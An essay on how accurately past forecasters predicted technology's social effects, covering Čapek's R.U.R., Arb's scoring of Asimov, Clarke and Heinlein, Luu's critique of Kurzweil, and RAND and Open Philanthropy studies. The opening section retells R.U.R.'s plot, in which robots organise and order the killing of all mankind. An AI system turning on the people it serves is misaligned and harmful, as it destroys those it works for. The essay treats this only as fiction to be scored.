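# How well people have predicted the social effects of new technologies, and what the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

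## The play R.U.R. and the steps from an invention to its social effects

For well over a century, engineers, novelists, economists and governments have forecast what new machines would do to work, family life, politics and human survival. Many of those forecasts are now old enough to check, and the results matter because people now make the same kind of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Whether people are as bad at this as is commonly believed depends on which part of a forecast one checks. The play *R.U.R.*, by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, is a useful example of why. The word "robot" comes from it, as do many of the hopes and fears that people still attach to thinking machines.

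Čapek published the play in Prague in 1920. The National Theatre there planned to give the first performance but had to postpone it until 25 January 1921. An amateur company in the provincial town of Hradec Králové ignored instructions to wait, performed the play on 2 January, and was heavily fined, according to the historian Anna Parker in Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own*. The New York production opened at the Garrick Theatre on 9 October 1922, according to Blackbird's *Producer’s Note* (2022), a reprint from the 1923 Theatre Guild edition. The play is therefore often dated 1922.

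### The effects in the play, and what has happened since

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923, English version) is set in an island factory that makes artificial workers, called robots, by the hundred thousand, from a synthetic living substance rather than metal. A robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It does the work of two and a half people and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Prices have already fallen to a third of their old level. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and poverty will be gone. When Alquist, the firm's builder, remarks that every worker in the world will be out of a job, Domin agrees and says he sees this as a liberation.

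The second act takes place ten years later. Workers in America have revolted against the robots and smashed them, people have armed the robots to fight the rebels, and governments have then used robots as soldiers in many wars. Births have stopped, and a newspaper reports another week without one. The robots then organise and order the killing of all mankind, and by the epilogue Alquist is the last man alive. Čapek doesn't say whether poverty ended in the meantime.

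People now work far fewer hours to buy food and manufactured goods than they did in 1920. Extreme poverty, which by the usual estimates then affected more than half the world, now affects roughly one person in ten. Electric power, fertiliser, assembly lines, trade and public policy brought about most of this, without any artificial people. Domin was right that goods would become cheaper and poverty would fall, but goods are not free and poverty has not ended. In *R.U.R. and the test of time*, Susan Stepney of the University of York also points out a gap in his reasoning, which is that people without wages cannot buy even cheap goods, let alone robots of their own.

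General unemployment has not come, though others have predicted it many times since. Machines did eliminate whole kinds of work. Farming employed about a quarter of American workers in 1920 and employs under 2% today, but most people found other jobs. Stepney thinks that robots are already taking jobs and that the people who lose them don't benefit from lower prices, but she gives no figures.

The end of births in the play is the most instructive case. Women worldwide had about five children each on average in 1950 and have a little over two now. In more than half of all countries the figure is below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady without migration, but no country is near zero. Demographers usually attribute the decline to longer schooling, contraception, lower child mortality, city life and the cost of raising children, and do not list robots as a cause. The decline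 was also under way in parts of Europe in the nineteenth century, and Parker notes that the Czechs were worrying about their own falling birth rate just after the First World War. Čapek may have taken an existing trend and given it a new cause. Even the play is unclear about the cause. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You’re Not a Robot*, a review of a new translation, attributes the end of births to "unknown reasons", and the factory's own scientist, Dr Gall, first admits that he does not know why it happened and then supposes that people have become superfluous.

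The play's prediction of robot soldiers came closest to being right. Armies use armed drones and missiles that steer themselves, and some of these weapons can pick out a target without a human operator. But most of them are flying machines under human command, not infantry that occupies cities. In the play, a workers' revolt leads governments to create robot armies, whereas real military engineers set out to build pilotless weapons from the start. Americans test-flew one in 1918, two years before Čapek published the play.

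That leaves revolt and extinction, and neither has happened. The workers' attack on the robots has real parallels, but English textile workers were breaking machines in the 1810s, so such attacks had already happened when Čapek wrote the play.

### Why the play is hard to score

The play's score depends heavily on which of two defensible rules is used. If only the direction of change counts, three of the six effects have come about to some degree: cheaper goods with less poverty, fewer births, and machines that fight. If the effects must also be anywhere near the size Čapek describes, none of the six has come about.

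The play does not say when its events take place. The synopsis printed with the English edition sets the story a few decades ahead. Stepney adds up the years that the inventors' experiments took and gets fifty or more. The poster for the 1921 opening put it around the year 2000. By any of these estimates, mankind should already have ended, but Čapek did not commit to any of them. His characters do predict how soon robots will change society. Busman, the business manager, bets that everything will cost a tenth as much in five years, and Domin says poverty will be gone in ten. Both predictions count from a time when a factory is selling robots at 150 dollars apiece, which has not happened yet.

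Čapek probably did not intend the play as a forecast. At a London debate on its meaning in June 1923, the writer G. K. Chesterton assumed that its subject was industry and capitalism (The Spectator, 1923). Čapek told his critics that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Jerz, *RUR*, 1999). In *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, the technology analyst John Jordan also reads the play as an attack on mechanisation and what it does to people, and he traces that attack to Čapek's disgust at the weapons of the First World War. It makes little sense to mark a satire wrong because mankind survives, or right because drones exist.

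The birth rate shows that a prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Someone who bet in 1920 on fewer births would have won, but winning would have been no evidence that they understood robots.

Much of the play cannot yet be judged right or wrong, because Čapek describes what would follow if factories sold workers able to do everything that people do, for less than a cent an hour, and nobody sells such workers. Most adults still have jobs, which is evidence that this condition has not been met but shows very little about what would happen if it were. The play's prediction of human extinction, like all such predictions, could never be recorded as correct, because nobody would be left to record it.

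### Thinking machines as an expected invention

Čapek was one of many writers who imagined intelligent machines before they existed. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*, published on The Technium, that people anticipated AI more widely and thoroughly than any other invention. He points to thousands of stories and hundreds of films, nearly all of which end in disaster. He allows that people may have longed to fly for longer, but says they gave little thought to how flying machines would change society, whereas they expected intelligent machines to have large social effects from the start. He contrasts AI with the internet, for which the closest anticipation he can find is a 1945 memo in which the scientist Vannevar Bush imagined a device holding linked scientific documents.

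Kelly's sorting of inventions into expected and unexpected is a judgement. He takes it from a 1963 book by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and concedes in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* that he knows of no data Clarke had for it. Clarke's test was whether a clever inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, would grasp what an invention was for, and robots easily pass it.

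If Kelly is right, there are unusually many old forecasts about thinking machines to check, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Writers borrow from one another, so a thousand stories of robot revolt count as far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. With so many guesses in print, some will also match events by luck. Kelly also thinks harms are easier to imagine than benefits, which would tilt the forecasts toward harms.

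### Five steps, with the car as the example

Another of Clarke's remarks is more useful for scoring forecasts. Kelly reports him as saying that the car was easy to imagine, because anyone could picture a carriage without a horse. Clarke thought it was harder to imagine what would follow once everybody had one, such as vast parking lots and drive-through services. The car and the parking lot are separate predictions, and a forecaster can get one right and miss the other. It therefore helps to split any forecast about a technology and society into five steps.

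A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, and by when. For example, someone might have forecast that by 1910 a car would be able to carry a family thirty miles in an hour without breaking down.

Uptake is how widely and how soon people and firms start using the technology, and for what. The United States had about 8,000 cars in 1900 and about 23 million in 1930. Falling prices contributed a lot to this growth. A Ford Model T cost about 850 dollars at its launch in 1908 and 260 dollars in 1925, which Stepney compares with the 150-dollar price of Čapek's robot. Someone in 1900 who understood engines perfectly could still have expected cars to remain a luxury for the rich.

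A direct effect is a change in the activity where people use the technology. Cars made journeys quicker and replaced horses, which took work away from grooms and carriage makers. A wider effect comes later and results from many people's responses. Once workers could drive, they could live further from work, so builders put up houses further out, shops followed, and the shops needed parking lots. The people who designed cars weren't trying to create suburbs, and nobody could have predicted them by studying the engine.

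The fifth step is the forecast's own influence on events. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed millions of visitors a model of America in 1960, crossed by fast motorways. The company sold cars, so it stood to gain from those roads. To the extent that the exhibit won support for them, the forecast helped to bring itself about. A warning can instead be a self-defeating forecast. If a campaigner warns that road deaths will keep rising and the government responds with speed limits and seat belts, the warning may lead to fewer deaths than it predicted.

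Each step adds its own chance of error. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of being right at each of the first four steps, given success at the ones before. The chance of getting all four right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This figure applies to the whole sequence, not to the final effect alone, which can have other causes. Suburbs might have grown along railway lines if the car had failed, just as births fell without robots. A scorer who checks only whether the final effect happened will therefore give the forecast credit even if every earlier step was wrong.

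Judged by these steps, *R.U.R.* looks more like several predictions than one. The capability it imagines has not arrived. Čapek is surprisingly careful about uptake. Factories must buy robots or go under, governments want them for their armies, shareholders refuse any limit on output, and the universities' petitions for restraint fail. A reader can find that account of competition convincing and still reject everything that follows. The wider effects are weaker, partly because Čapek changes one thing and leaves the rest of the world as it was. Ships and telegrams serve his island of the future, as Stepney points out, although airlines were already carrying passengers when Čapek wrote the play. On the fifth step, Kelly, in The Technium, blames stories of this kind for some of the public's present wariness of AI and for attempts to regulate it early. He may be right, but he cites no survey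 that would separate the effect of fiction from that of experience.

### Four terms

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match results. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Assessing calibration requires many forecasts with numerical probabilities, so nobody can assess Čapek's or calculate his Brier score, a common measure of how far stated probabilities are from outcomes.

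A reference class is the set of past cases compared with a new case, and a base rate is how often something happened within that class. The choice of class can determine the forecast. For example, someone judging in 1900 whether the car would put transport workers permanently out of work could have looked at earlier forms of transport, such as the railway, or at labour-saving machines of every sort, and these two classes may have different base rates.

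Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the definition depends on effects, a machine could be extremely capable and still not meet it, if few people used it or if they used it only for small things. Forecasting that transformative AI will arrive by some year therefore means forecasting its capability, uptake, direct effects and wider effects. The most obvious reference class for such a forecast is earlier changes of that size, and it has only two members, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

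## How old predictions are collected and scored

Čapek got three out of six social effects right by one reasonable rule and none by another. Someone who scores hundreds of predictions has to make that choice for each one. Scorers usually choose a source, such as a book, and extract every prediction in it. They then decide what would count as true, find out what happened, and compare the result with a simple baseline such as "nothing changes". Each step can raise or lower the final percentage, and different scorers have given the same forecaster scores of 86% and 7%.

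### Choosing a source and listing its predictions

Most people encounter old predictions in lists of famous mistakes. Because the compilers look for failures, these lists can show that clever people have been wrong but not how often. Admirers of a forecaster collect the successes instead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed the evidence on forecasts of ten years or more for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Most of the arguments he had seen were anecdotal. People who thought such forecasting feasible listed a few successes, and those who thought it impossible listed a few failures.

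Some of the quotations are also unreliable. People often quote Ken Olsen, founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, as saying that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home, and they usually date the remark to a meeting in 1977. Olsen later said that he had meant a computer that ran the whole house, not a machine for personal use. The remark was badly wrong as people usually read it, but fairly accurate if he meant what he later said, since few households have put one computer in charge of everything. His explanation came afterwards and suited him, so it doesn't settle which reading is right.

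Admirers also misreport predictions. Some credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting the digital currency Bitcoin. In the interview they rely on, Fuller predicted an accounting system that would treat wealth as energy, so that wealth could never be lost and the whole world would prosper. Bitcoin takes a lot of energy to produce but otherwise has little in common with that system.

Taking every prediction from a whole book avoids most of this, but people disagree about how many predictions a book contains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and later years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives Kurzweil's own count of 108 predictions that had come due. Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) counts 147 for 2009, and volunteers led by the researcher Stuart Armstrong later worked from a list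 of 172.

The same problem arises with language models. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov and asked it to find the predictions about technology. It returned between 6 and 17, depending on the run. One reason such counts vary is that a sentence can contain several claims. For example, Kurzweil expected computers in sizes from rings and pins to credit cards and books, which a scorer can count as one prediction or four.

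### Deciding what would count as true

Some old forecasts are easy to check. Muehlhauser cites one from 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Others are vague, so the scorer has to decide what counts as correct. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not specify how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that a central data store with wide access would exist some time between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

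Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score, because reliable data on the outcome may be missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers working for Muehlhauser found two sources to check it against, but the two differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

### Comparing the result with a simple rule

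A prediction can also come true and be worthless, as the social scientist Fred Charles Iklé pointed out in "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", an essay in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). Anyone can make trivial predictions that come true, so counting correct predictions does not separate good forecasters from cautious ones.

Scorers can partly correct for this by working out how a simple rule would have done. For example, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote in the same issue that the world would have about 7.2 billion people in 2000 if current tendencies merely continued. Their own projection, which took account of what they knew about population, was 6.4 billion. Assuming no change from 1967 would have given about 3.5 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so their projection was closer than either simple rule, and their extra work evidently improved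 it.

Few predictions about technology and society can be compared with a simple extrapolation, because there is no series of past figures to extend. Muehlhauser suggests that a poll of educated people, taken when the forecast was made, could also serve as a baseline, but such polls are rare. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem in his studies of political experts by giving each question a fixed set of answers, so that a random guesser would get a half or a third of them right. Asimov's essays had no fixed set of answers, so no one can calculate how well a random guesser would have done. A baseline matters because getting half of one's predictions right is a poor record if they were near-certainties or had even odds, but an excellent one if each seemed to have a one-in-ten chance at the time.

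Iklé doubted that accuracy was the right measure. He cared about what he called guiding predictions, which describe what will follow from the choices open to people. Such a prediction is good if people who follow it end up better off than they would have by following another, but usually nobody can find out whether they did. An investor who picks Ford shares over Chrysler shares can look up later how Chrysler did, but someone who buys a Ford car never learns how they would have fared with a Chrysler. Forecasts of a technology's wider effects are mostly like the car example, because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

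Iklé also pointed out that people's interests change. Nearly everyone who wrote about the future in 1967 treated space travel as a major topic, and he wondered whether people in 2000 would find a new space mission any more exciting than a new dam in Oklahoma. A modern scorer who picks out the "important" predictions may therefore be using a standard the forecaster didn't share.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

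If a forecaster states probabilities, a scorer can do better than count hits. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

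*How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto 2022) shows how Open Philanthropy's staff write forecasts that can be scored with this formula. Each has a probability, a statement, a deadline and a space to record the outcome later. One gives an 80% chance that a research institute will hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by 1 July 2022. The squared gap is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose the institute makes the hires, and the same forecaster gave 60% and 10% to two other events that did not happen. The three squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.14.

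Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying either 100% or 60% raises the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

Most old predictions don't include probabilities, so anyone calculating a Brier score for them has to assume some, and the score depends on that assumption. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research judged 23 of Asimov's long-range predictions right and 29 wrong, but Asimov gave no probabilities. If he was 95% sure of each, his Brier score is about 0.50 (lower is better). If he thought each had an even chance, it is 0.25. Spicer calls Brier scoring inappropriate for texts of this sort.

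Words such as "likely" cannot replace numerical probabilities, because people interpret them differently. In 1961 President Kennedy's military chiefs told him that a plan to overthrow the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop that asked people to turn the phrase into a number. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent had proposed attaching numerical odds to such phrases in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), but the proposal did not prevail. "Could", "might" and "may" are even worse. Gardner points out in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Tetlock, that a forecaster who uses them could be saying almost anything.

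### Karnofsky and Luu on the record of futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often replied that past thinkers had predicted the distant future badly. To test this, Karnofsky had Arb score predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein (*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, 2022). He chose them because he vaguely remembered them being called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only their nonfiction, because the writers were famous for their stories and not for being right.

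Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted predictions by computer search and by hand. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Contractors then marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Karnofsky kept those with a horizon of at least 30 years. His percentages leave out the ambiguous group, while the second percentage in the table counts all of it as wrong.

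| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ambiguous left out | Right, ambiguous counted as wrong | Right among difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke was solid and Heinlein was bad, since many of Heinlein's correct predictions were claims like the one that nobody would travel in time. He called the three writers' overall record "fine". Arb itself concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech,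 2022) that the three weren't great but weren't terrible.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion from a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He scored their predictions as written. Several people's predictions were too vague to score or looked too far ahead. Of the rest, the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu found some better forecasters, including a programmer who got about half right, but he picked them from memory and says this may have biased the choice.

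Part of the gap comes from Luu's stricter scoring, which counts a near miss as a miss. Counting every prediction in Arb's ambiguous group as a miss would lower Asimov's score from 44% to 35%. That overstates the effect, because Luu would drop the truly ambiguous predictions, so near misses explain at most about nine points of the 37-point gap between Asimov and Kurzweil. Luu accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he assessed.

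Luu also objects to some of the predictions Arb marked as right. They include a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport and a statement that something "may well" happen, neither of which Luu would count as a prediction. He did not rescore the whole set, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from such disagreements. Spicer's test gives some indication of how much verdicts vary. In one Asimov article, a language model and Arb's scorers found ten of the same predictions and gave seven of them the same mark. The model's marks were generally harsher.

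Readers who commented on Karnofsky's article objected to some scores as too generous and to others as too harsh. Arb had credited Heinlein with predicting that a central electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. One reader objected that autopilots are not central control, and Arb changed the score to ambiguous. In 1949, eight years before the first satellite, Heinlein also said that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, which the same reader thought unfair. But Heinlein had said it while describing hospitals on the Moon for old people, so he probably meant travel for the masses. Two other readers disagreed about a set of French pictures from 1899 that showed life in the year 2000. One called the vast majority comically bad, while the other thought more than half were accurate if judged by what the machines did and not by their style.

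Easy predictions explain less of Asimov's and Clarke's scores than one might expect, because they did slightly better on the difficult ones. This is Karnofsky's strongest evidence, but it depends on difficulty ratings that the scorers made after they knew the outcomes, and some of those ratings were disputable. For example, Arb lowered its difficulty rating of Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth, over Karnofsky's objection. The ratings make a large difference for Heinlein, who got one difficult prediction right and sixteen wrong.

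Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who was chosen and how they wrote. Kurzweil attached dates to specific products, whereas the three writers were usually vague, and a vague statement is easier to mark as right. Selection may also have biased the two samples in opposite directions. A writer whose imagined future soon looked silly may have been less likely to join the "Big Three", as one of Karnofsky's readers suggested, while Wikipedia's futurists may owe some of their fame to bold claims.

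Several people have scored Kurzweil's predictions, so some of these influences can be separated in his case. The 86% is his own figure. Of his 147 predictions for 2009, he marked 115 "entirely correct" and 12 "essentially correct", meaning likely to come true within a year or two. He marked only three wrong. Some of his verdicts are very generous. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried music players in their pockets and could buy jackets with extra pockets for gadgets. He marked the prediction about rings, pins, credit cards and books "essentially correct", but Luu marked a version of it wrong because only the book-sized computers were in use.

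Kurzweil has a reasonable argument for some leniency. He has bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. If one first passed in 2033, he would lose the bet, but his forecast would have been far closer to the truth than one that put the event centuries away. Luu answers that this defence works only if a forecaster's correct predictions are also bold. The few predictions by Kurzweil that Luu scored as correct were mostly dull, such as that the world economy would not collapse and that deaf people would go on getting cochlear implants.

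Armstrong's volunteers also marked the 2009 predictions, and judged about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Much of the fall from 86% to about half therefore came from having other people do the marking. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse, with false and weakly false marks outnumbering the true ones by almost three to one. Luu notes that these totals count individual marks, although the volunteers chose which predictions to mark. When he averaged the marks for each of the 105 predictions, 3 were closest to "true" and 32 to "false". Averaging shrinks both groups by moving disputed predictions towards the middle, but the imbalance is still large.

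Luu's 7% comes from yet another list, on Wikipedia, of predictions for dates between 1985 and 2019. He chose it because a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited it in support of the 86% claim. He judged 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 if borderline cases count. The 86% and the 7% therefore come from different predictions as well as different judges.

Karnofsky and Luu are each most convincing on a different question. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can say anything non-obvious about the world decades ahead and sometimes be right, and Asimov and Clarke are good evidence that they can. Luu asked whether someone who acted on a futurist's dated, specific claims would have done well, and for the futurists he scored, the answer is no. He also fairly objects to how Arb's percentages are used, because a 44% hit rate on loosely worded statements does not show that precise forecasts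 would do equally well.

Arb also labelled each prediction as being about what technology could do or about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. The three writers together got 110 right and 106 wrong on the first kind, or 51%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 61 right and 112 wrong on the second, or 35%. All three did better on the technology itself, Asimov by 73% to 32%, Clarke by 51% to 40% and Heinlein by 41% to 19%. A stricter judge would lower these figures, perhaps by different amounts for the two kinds, since statements about culture tend to be vaguer.

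## How often forecasts came true in large samples

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, studied a wider range of forecasters than Arb did, comparing predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, a gap similar to the one Arb later found between predictions about society and predictions about technology.

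That comparison is the most direct evidence on whether people find effects harder to predict than inventions. Wise's abstract reports a statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as large, but it doesn't give the size of the difference or the number of predictions of each kind. Wise also had to decide whether each predicted effect had come about, which is usually harder than deciding whether a machine exists.

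The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* gives more of Wise's figures, sorted by subject, but does not separate forecasts of effects from forecasts of technologies. Among the 18 subject areas, housing had the lowest share of correct forecasts (18% of 22) and new materials had the highest (78% of 18). The median share was 45%, and the middle half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%. Some areas had so few forecasts that luck could account for part of the spread.

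Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay as they were.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, counted about 45% of these forecasts as accurate. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently graded each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one, with 3 meaning "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

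The judges gave the best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave the worst to forecasts of human hibernation (for hours or for months), mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence. The judges differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred. But Hines, a futurist puzzled by the low score, got a similar result when he graded the list himself. He judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close.

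Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, while fewer than half were right in each of the other fields. He attributes this to the equipment used in computing and communication, which by 1967 had already been getting steadily better and cheaper. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their work improved the equipment further, so the trend continued. A forecaster could therefore estimate when an ordinary business would be able to afford a computer without knowing how engineers would build it, but had no similar data for technologies such as human hibernation.

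The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) treats it as a strong guide to nearly 50 years of progress in chips. But people remember Moore's law because it lasted. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, yet airliners today fly no faster than they did then. Luu found that the futurist Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important and likely to continue just before it stopped. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is sensible, but he drew it from a case where he already knew which trends had continued.

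Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, about twice as many as did. He rejects a milder reading, in which they gave most of the items perhaps a 65 to 90% chance, because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Taken literally, that covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so everything on the main list should have been above 83%.

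This may put too much weight on a loose phrase, and Kahn and Wiener also said that the book was not an attempt to predict. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score is about 0.45. On a milder reading of 65%, it is about 0.29, still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every innovation a 50% chance.

### RAND's expert panels of 1964

Kahn had earlier worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to advise the US Air Force. RAND ran one of the first large Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The respondents sat on six panels, covering science, population,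 automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

The answers could change a lot between rounds. The science panel's median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the question, and some panel members had come and gone, so they could not say how much of the agreement came from people persuading one another, and agreement would not show that the forecast was right.

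The panels' combined answers described a 1984 with a permanent base on the Moon, astronauts who had flown past Mars and Venus, and machines that translated languages. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars. The population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the true figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Its members had deliberately forecast less growth than a simple extension of past trends, mostly because they expected people to accept birth control. They expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own review of the survey, notes that the population had reached 7.8 billion by 2020. It also lists artificial organs, automatic translation and oral contraceptives among the successes, although American women had been able to buy the contraceptive pill since 1960.

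Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy, checked 61 of the panels' forecasts and found 11 right, or 18%. Some of the failures are debatable. The weapons panel expected soldiers to carry a light, cheap rocket weapon. Mullins's researchers noted that armies had had the bazooka since 1942, and under Mullins's rules a forecast fails if the technology arrived decades earlier than predicted. But Gordon and Helmer's fuller description, of silent plastic projectiles lit with a match, does not sound much like a bazooka.

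Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* revisits another Delphi survey, from 1969. Kreling asked the contributors years later to review their forecasts, which had proved too optimistic. Many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### How close the dates were

Mullins's 61 RAND forecasts belong to a much larger set. She had earlier worked on *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), a study of about 300 forecasts. Both studies count a forecast as successful if it misses the date of the event by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

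*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this rule, 38 to 39% of the earlier study's forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further did. For the later study, Open Philanthropy picked documents it considered rigorous, mostly from governments, the United Nations and research institutes. Mullins's team extracted 761 usable forecasts of ten years or more and could check 435, of which 152, or 35%, succeeded. The success rate was 41% for forecasts about population, 37% for technology and 18% for the economy.

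Mullins found that forecasts did not become less accurate as they looked further ahead. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time and those of more than 20 years 36%. The scoring rule partly explains this, because it allows three years' error either way on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one. If an event is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years, as Mullins assumed, a guess has about a 12% chance of success at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did much better than chance, while those of more than 20 years may have done only slightly better.

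The guesser would succeed 21% of the time, averaged over all forecast lengths. Mullins concludes that every forecasting method did better than this, but her test showed only that none was significantly worse. Forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 48% of the time and those from computer models 38%, both clearly better than the guesser. Expert panels were right 16% of the time. All but one of their forecasts came from RAND's 1964 survey, so that figure is weak evidence about expert panels in general. The methods were also applied to different subjects. For example, one of the documents that extended trends was a UN study of city and country populations, which usually change slowly.

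The two studies differ on how often expert forecasts come true. In the earlier one, expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, and Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods for predicting when. In Mullins's main analysis, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts that extended numerical trends.

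The studies agree that forecasters predicted dates that were too early about as often as dates that were too late. This contradicts a common impression, shared by Muehlhauser, who wrote in a short post, *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists had been fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible but often expected it too soon. The two findings can be reconciled because an error in years can be measured only if the event has happened. In Mullins's analysis, the event had happened for 236 of 423 forecasts. The other 187 include events expected by dates long past, which count as failures but not as late. RAND's panels are an extreme case. Most of the events they predicted had not happened at all, but those that had happened came an average of about six years sooner than expected.

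### Why some studies find 70% or more

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, found forecasts to be much more accurate. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a newsmagazine article, a think-tank book and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded them from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. This pattern matches Albright's result for computing. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not explain why.

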